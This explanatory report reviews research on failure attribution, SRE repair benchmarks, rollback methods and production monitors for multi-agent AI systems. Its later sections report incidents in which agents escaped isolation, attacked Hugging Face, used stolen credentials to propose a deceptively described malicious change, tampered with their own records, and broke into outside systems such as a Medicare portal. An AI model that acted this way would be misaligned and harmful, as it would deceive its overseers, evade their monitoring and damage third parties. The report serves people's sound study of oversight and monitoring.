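Failure attribution means reading the record of a failed run and identifying the agent and step that caused the failure. The standard test is Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for short runs, which average 9 steps, and long runs, which average 29.

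| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The models did much better than random guessing but named the wrong step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The percentages come from only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the best and worst models on long runs differ by four correct answers. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it tested was much worse at naming the step than at naming the agent.

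The internal activity of small models may contain information about an error that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labeled runs. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that focus on the faulty step and the parts that produce its answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30%. The researchers did not test this on the large models in the table, whose internal activity is not available to outsiders.

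#### Problems with the labels

Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the human label. Both could be right, because the human annotators marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest step that led to it. For example, a plan may contain a false assumption long before an agent acts on it.

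Other labels identify the wrong cause. In 26 of the 58 long runs in the full benchmark, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 failures, the label identifies another agent as the cause, most often the one browsing the web. This finding comes from a text search of all the runs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotation.

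Many failures also have no single cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* looked for the first action after which an agent could no longer reach the right result. Most failures in its sample had no such action, because the agent had left something out instead of doing something wrong. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a later version of the benchmark have several acceptable answers. It also measures how often a method picks a step within one or three steps of the labelled one, which may be close enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

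#### Larger tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, made by putting errors into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 9,533 runs in a similar way for *Aegis*. Training models on these runs improved their attribution, including on the original Who&When, whose errors occurred naturally.

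But planted errors can be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time. In the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record reasoning, it found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, planting the error had removed the reasoning from all later steps, so choosing the last step with recorded reasoning found the error in 99.7% of runs. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. A method may therefore score high on this part of the test only because it has learned to recognize planted text.

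The errors in Who&When, by contrast, arose naturally, but they come from an older model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that GPT-4o generated the runs. Current agents' errors may be harder to trace if obvious ones have become less common.

### How the agents' organization affects errors

An error is easier to trace if a check stops it before it spreads, and how the agents are organized determines where such checks can happen. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in Minecraft. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and allowed each arrangement about the same amount of computing.

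- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralized agents discuss the task with one another and reach a consensus.
- Centralized agents report to a coordinator, which checks and combines their work.
- Hybrid systems have a coordinator and also let the agents talk to one another.

Their best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, rather than the increase in wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a system that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a related limit for a simple model in which agents do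 separate parts of a task and any remaining error makes the whole task fail. In that model, the system's probability of failure is at most one agent's probability of failure times the number of agents.

The table compares the amplification figures with the share of failed tasks, calculated from the average success rates.

| Organization | Error amplification in the agents' work | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Average turns per task |
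|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 28 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often on these averages. But adding a coordinator only brought the failure rate back to that of a single agent, and took almost four times as many turns. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems.

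A coordinator reduced some kinds of error more than others. Agents lost track of earlier information at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 24.1% when they worked independently. The rate of contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Communication also created new errors, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8% with a coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid systems.

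The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at the same time, a coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, the team did 50% worse. Adding agents mainly to contain errors can therefore make the result worse if the task is hard to divide.

In the 40-place example, a coordinator would help most at the first handoff, where it could stop the wrong fee before three agents received it. But if it approved the fee, all three would receive a wrong figure that appeared to have been checked.

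### Diagnosing and repairing live services

Keeping online services running, the job of site reliability engineers, is a direct test of repair across a connected system. A web shop may consist of dozens of small services, such as payments, stock and shipping, and a fault in one can cause errors in several others. Two recent benchmarks give AI agents access to running systems of this kind, introduce faults and record how far the agents get toward repairing them.

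#### One problem at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems. An agent had 30 minutes to investigate each problem, submit a diagnosis and then try to fix the problem. An AI judge scored the diagnosis against a checklist, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Programs tested whether the fault was gone and the service was healthy. The table shows results from runs without distracting faults.

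| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair after a correct diagnosis | Repair after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 76% | 61% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 64% | 53% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 79% | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 40% | 27% | 68% | 22% |

Agents were much more likely to repair a fault they had diagnosed correctly, though part of the difference may arise because some faults are harder both to diagnose and to fix. Agents also repaired many faults they had misdiagnosed. Sometimes they recognized a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. In other cases they saw that the problem persisted, revised their explanation and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct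 one. An agent repairing a running service gets immediate evidence about whether the repair worked, which an agent correcting a report does not.

When the researchers added short, harmless disturbances, every agent correctly diagnosed fewer problems. Agents tended to pursue the first abnormality they saw, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

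Faults below the level of the application were especially difficult. In one problem, a damaged disk caused occasional read errors. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code always blamed the application's error handling and never suggested examining the disk. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault 28% of the time on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, compared with 61% on problems from older benchmarks.

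#### About sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task continuous. The benchmark introduced about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at once on average. Every two minutes, an agent received the alerts so far and had 110 seconds to work. Nobody told it when a new fault began. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent got credit only for repairs made before then.

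The researchers measured three stages: connecting a fault's alerts to an incident, naming the exact service and component responsible, and repairing the fault. They tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Alerts connected to the incident | Cause located | Repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% |
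| Fixed rules, no AI | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Keep-agent, which had the best overall score, groups alerts with fixed rules and uses a language model to diagnose the cause and choose a repair. ReAct is a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for the same fault, which it did three times.

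The agents' main problem was repairing faults rather than reaching the right service. For most methods that took action, more than half of the actions targeted a service with an active fault, but the remedies usually didn't work. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired.

The time limit also explains much of the low repair rate. Among the methods that repaired anything, the median successful repair took 7 to 13 minutes, about as long as a typical fault lasted. ReAct repaired 50% of faults in easier runs with only five faults, all of which stayed active until the end, and 18% with ten faults. These runs differed from the long ones in other ways, so the number of faults may not account for the whole change.

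The very different repair rates in SREGym and SRE-Marathon are therefore compatible. An agent can often fix one known problem in half an hour, but it usually runs out of time when it must sort out overlapping problems in short sessions. Tian and colleagues also chose cheaper models, so stronger ones might do better on the same schedule.

Some attempted repairs may have made matters worse. With Kimi K2.5, four methods left users with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than they had in a run without any agent. The comparison is rough because each application had only one such reference run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code's runs had 19% fewer failed or slow requests than the reference, even though Claude Code repaired nothing.

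### Rollback and compensation

Rolling a system back to an earlier version can be fast because it doesn't require a new solution. In one SRE-Marathon run, a faulty release stopped a shop's checkout service. Keep-agent identified the release and rolled it back within three minutes, and the service recovered about five minutes later. In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code found the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It tried the correct rollback two minutes before the fault was scheduled to end, which was too late for the rollback to take effect.

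Rollback is harder when an agent has taken many actions in different systems. Databases avoid half-finished changes by grouping operations into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that transactions work poorly for long tasks involving outside companies. The usual alternative is the saga, a method from 1987 that divides a long task into steps and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and then fails to book a hotel, the system cancels the flight booking.

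*POLAR* (2026) describes two ways to apply such ideas to AI agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, and carries them out in reverse order if something fails. Stratus, the agent tested in SREGym, saves the system's state before each group of actions and keeps a list of what it has done. If the actions make the system worse, a separate undo agent reverses them, and Stratus can then try something else.

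The main objection to SagaLLM in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* is that a language model that writes its own compensating actions can get them wrong. Stratus depends on a measure of whether the system has become worse, so it may keep a harmful change that the measure misses. *POLAR* instead works out the recovery steps before an action takes place, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action.

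Clark and colleagues credit the undo-and-retry method for Stratus's repair rate, the highest in SREGym, but their evidence is limited. When both agents used the same model and there were no disturbances, Stratus repaired 78.5% of problems and Claude Code 75.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. With disturbances, Stratus's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. The two agents also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much undoing failed attempts contributes.

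Tests of recovery remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes. None of them measured whether an agent could reverse its outside actions after its permission to act had expired. In the 40-place example, the payments agent could face this problem if the company discovered the wrong fee after the agent had lost access to the bank account.

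Restoring an agent can itself cause errors. If the agent returns to a point before it made a payment, it may have no record of the payment and make it again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a unique key, so the bank can ignore a duplicate. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent writes its request afresh each time. If the wording changes slightly, a key based on it may change too, and the bank would then pay twice.

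Agent libOS deals with this risk by blocking automatic retries of any external action whose result is unknown. If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, the system waits for evidence of whether the money moved, such as the bank's record.

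## Reports from deployed systems

SREGym introduces every fault itself, so the ones an agent fails to fix can be counted. A company that runs agents on its own work knows only about the errors that somebody has found. It can measure the checker's precision by having people review the alarms and count how many are right. It can't calculate the detection rate without knowing how many errors the checker missed.

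The company cannot tell from its records whether sixty confirmed alarms represent 60% of the worker's errors or 10% of them.

People can narrow the range by examining a random sample of the work that the checker passed. With less effort, they can have a second checker search the same work and compare the two lists of errors, a method ecologists use to count animals. If the first checker finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, then the second found two thirds of the first one's errors. If it also found two thirds of all errors, there are 75 in total. The two lists contain 70 different errors, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kind of error, their lists will overlap more than those of independent checkers would, and the estimate will be too low.

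A checker also can't flag work it never receives. If a monitor reads 80% of what a company's agents do and catches 75% of the errors there, it catches only 60% of all errors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside exercise meant partly to estimate what share of OpenAI's internal agent activity its monitors covered.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

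In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually candid account of how the researchers used AI to read the records and what went wrong.

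Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed layers of further agents. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of model time for free and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

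That comes to about $300 per transcript, although some of the money paid for analyzing the messages. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a Django patch at high effort for 12 cents. The cost of checking one patch is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding out what hundreds of agents did over several days.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for agents that had tampered with their own records and found 96 cases, or about 7% of the transcripts. It missed several cases that the researchers knew of, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

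The analysis agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers then had a second analysis agent review the episode, and its assessment was even less accurate. It replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because the agent proposing the change had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

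This is what one would expect of a checker that reads the worker's whole case before forming a view. It might also reflect the models' shared background. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did the analysis, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Nobody repeated the analysis with another developer's model, so the investigation can't separate these explanations.

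Checking the analysis by hand was difficult because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Short excerpts from the transcripts also made little sense without context. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat.

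Some of the findings are more reliable because the researchers could check them against known facts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. They also tested their method of reconstructing times against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. They had no comparable test for their findings about the agents' motives, which relied on anecdotes that the analysis agents had chosen and summarized. Hall and Thompson could calculate detection rates for AI auditors because people had labeled their transcripts, but METR had no such labels.

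The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* examines why they failed and draws partly on the outside researchers' assessment.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that the company later found had missed something. Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and disclosed them on July 30.

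Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across this set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. A more accurate reviewer would have missed the incident too, because the search never reached those transcripts.

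Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The new search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four are too few to establish a detection rate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four are also not a random sample, since earlier searches had already found them and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the new search. Incidents that nobody has found may be harder to recognize.

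At this scale, wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts would have left people about 9,200 false alarms to read.

### Monitors in production

AI companies also use checkers to watch their agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Anthropic monitors its own use of Claude, and its *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which does not hold up the agent's work, from interventions that can block an action, such as pull request reviews.

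An asynchronous monitor limits the damage only if somebody responds to its alarm. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that. Instant detection would have shortened the episode by less than a tenth, because most of the time passed after the review began.

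Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may also become less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that as models become more capable, more of their thinking may not appear in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This would make ordinary mistakes harder to locate. A checker could still see that an invoice amount was wrong, but not that the worker had mistaken a subtotal for the total.

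One response is to examine the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has developed tools that translate this activity into text, and the company now runs monitors in production that build on them. But Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, which also read internal activity, removed only about a third of shared errors.

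Outsiders have seldom been able to judge how well these monitors work. One exception is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in which three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

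The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. It gives a specific reason for caution about companies' public accounts of their own checkers, because people who read only the public version of the report would have formed too favorable a view. These monitors also look mainly for misconduct, so even a good record wouldn't show how often they notice honest mistakes.

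### Code review and the time people have for it

Software companies can see whether anyone changes the code after an AI reviewer comments on it, as GitHub does. This is useful evidence of whether programmers act on the comments, but it doesn't show how many were right. A programmer may ignore a correct comment for lack of time, or make a needless edit because that is quicker than arguing.

The share of comments that lead to changes also depends on how a company organizes its reviews, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared a pipeline with an open discussion. A reviewer can raise its rate by mentioning only the most obvious faults. If one reviewer makes ten comments and eight lead to changes, its rate is 80%. If another makes 40 comments and 20 lead to changes, its rate is 50%, but it may have improved the code more. Neither rate includes the errors that the reviewers missed.

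Some evidence suggests that people's time has become the limiting factor. Shen and colleagues cite measurements from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. They also cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. The number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the effect wore off after two months. On one project, a single developer produced as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in three years without one.

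If each pull request takes 91% longer to review and a team also submits 50% more of them, the total time needed for review nearly triples. But the measurements don't show that AI caused the whole rise, since teams that use AI heavily may differ from others. Reviews could also take longer because the changes are larger or the reviewers are more careful. The time finished changes spend waiting for a reviewer would be better evidence.

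An AI reviewer relieves this pressure only if it lets people read less or review faster. In the survey that Kerner reported, most respondents said that developers still check most or all AI-generated code by hand. Those teams have to read the AI reviewer's comments as well, which adds to their work unless the comments speed up the human review.

### When the reviewer gets tired

Sending people more cases to review can make the outcome worse if their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies this with a simulation. An automatic checker gives each action a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a simulated human reviewer decides on the rest.

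Turan tested 125 actions, mostly chosen to be difficult. Of these, 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first. After a certain number of reviews, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
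|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer stops more dangerous actions by seeing fewer cases. Some dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer stays alert for the others. Choosing the cases well helps about as much as doubling the number of reviews a reviewer can do before tiring. A reviewer who tires after 25 reviews and sees the best share of actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% for a reviewer who tires after 50 and sees everything.

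The simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. As Turan acknowledges, the pattern follows from assuming that people tire steadily, and the rate is invented. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, so the true losses could be larger. What counts as dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the actions, the cautious reviewer labeled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87.

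Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in normal use. There, a reviewer would spend most of their attention on harmless actions, so it matters more that the checker raises few false alarms.

The order of review also matters. In this model, a reviewer who started with the riskiest actions could check every action without doing any worse, because the extra cases would come after the important ones. A team could review a day's finished work in this order, but it is harder when an agent is waiting for permission to continue, because the reviewer has to take cases roughly as they arrive.

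### Problems that people found but had not yet fixed

Repairs can also fall behind when the checker works well. In 2026 organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found in their existing software. AI was only the checker in this case, because the flaws were not errors by an AI worker. But the organizations had the same problem as a company whose checker finds more errors than its staff can fix.

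Hurried repairs can also cause damage. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to patching such flaws, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

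If AI finds 100 flaws a week and a team can safely patch 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week. Finding 200 a week would not increase repairs, although it might help the team choose the most serious flaws. The team could patch faster by testing less, but more of its patches would cause damage. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attacker is to use the flaw before it is patched and how much harm a failed patch would do.

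Responses are also delayed when the people who need to act don't know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

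OpenAI therefore notified the government between two and four months after the breach. That gap includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it then took to tell the government, and the two dates alone don't show how long each part lasted. A better monitor would shorten the time to discovery, but reducing the delay after that requires a rule about whom to tell and how soon. Until September, the government could not use its own records to check what the agent had reached, or decide whether anyone else needed to know.

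In Anthropic's fourth incident, the break-in happened in January and Anthropic found it in August. By September 9, it had notified everyone affected. A strict notification deadline would have made little difference, because Anthropic did not know about the break-in for about seven months.
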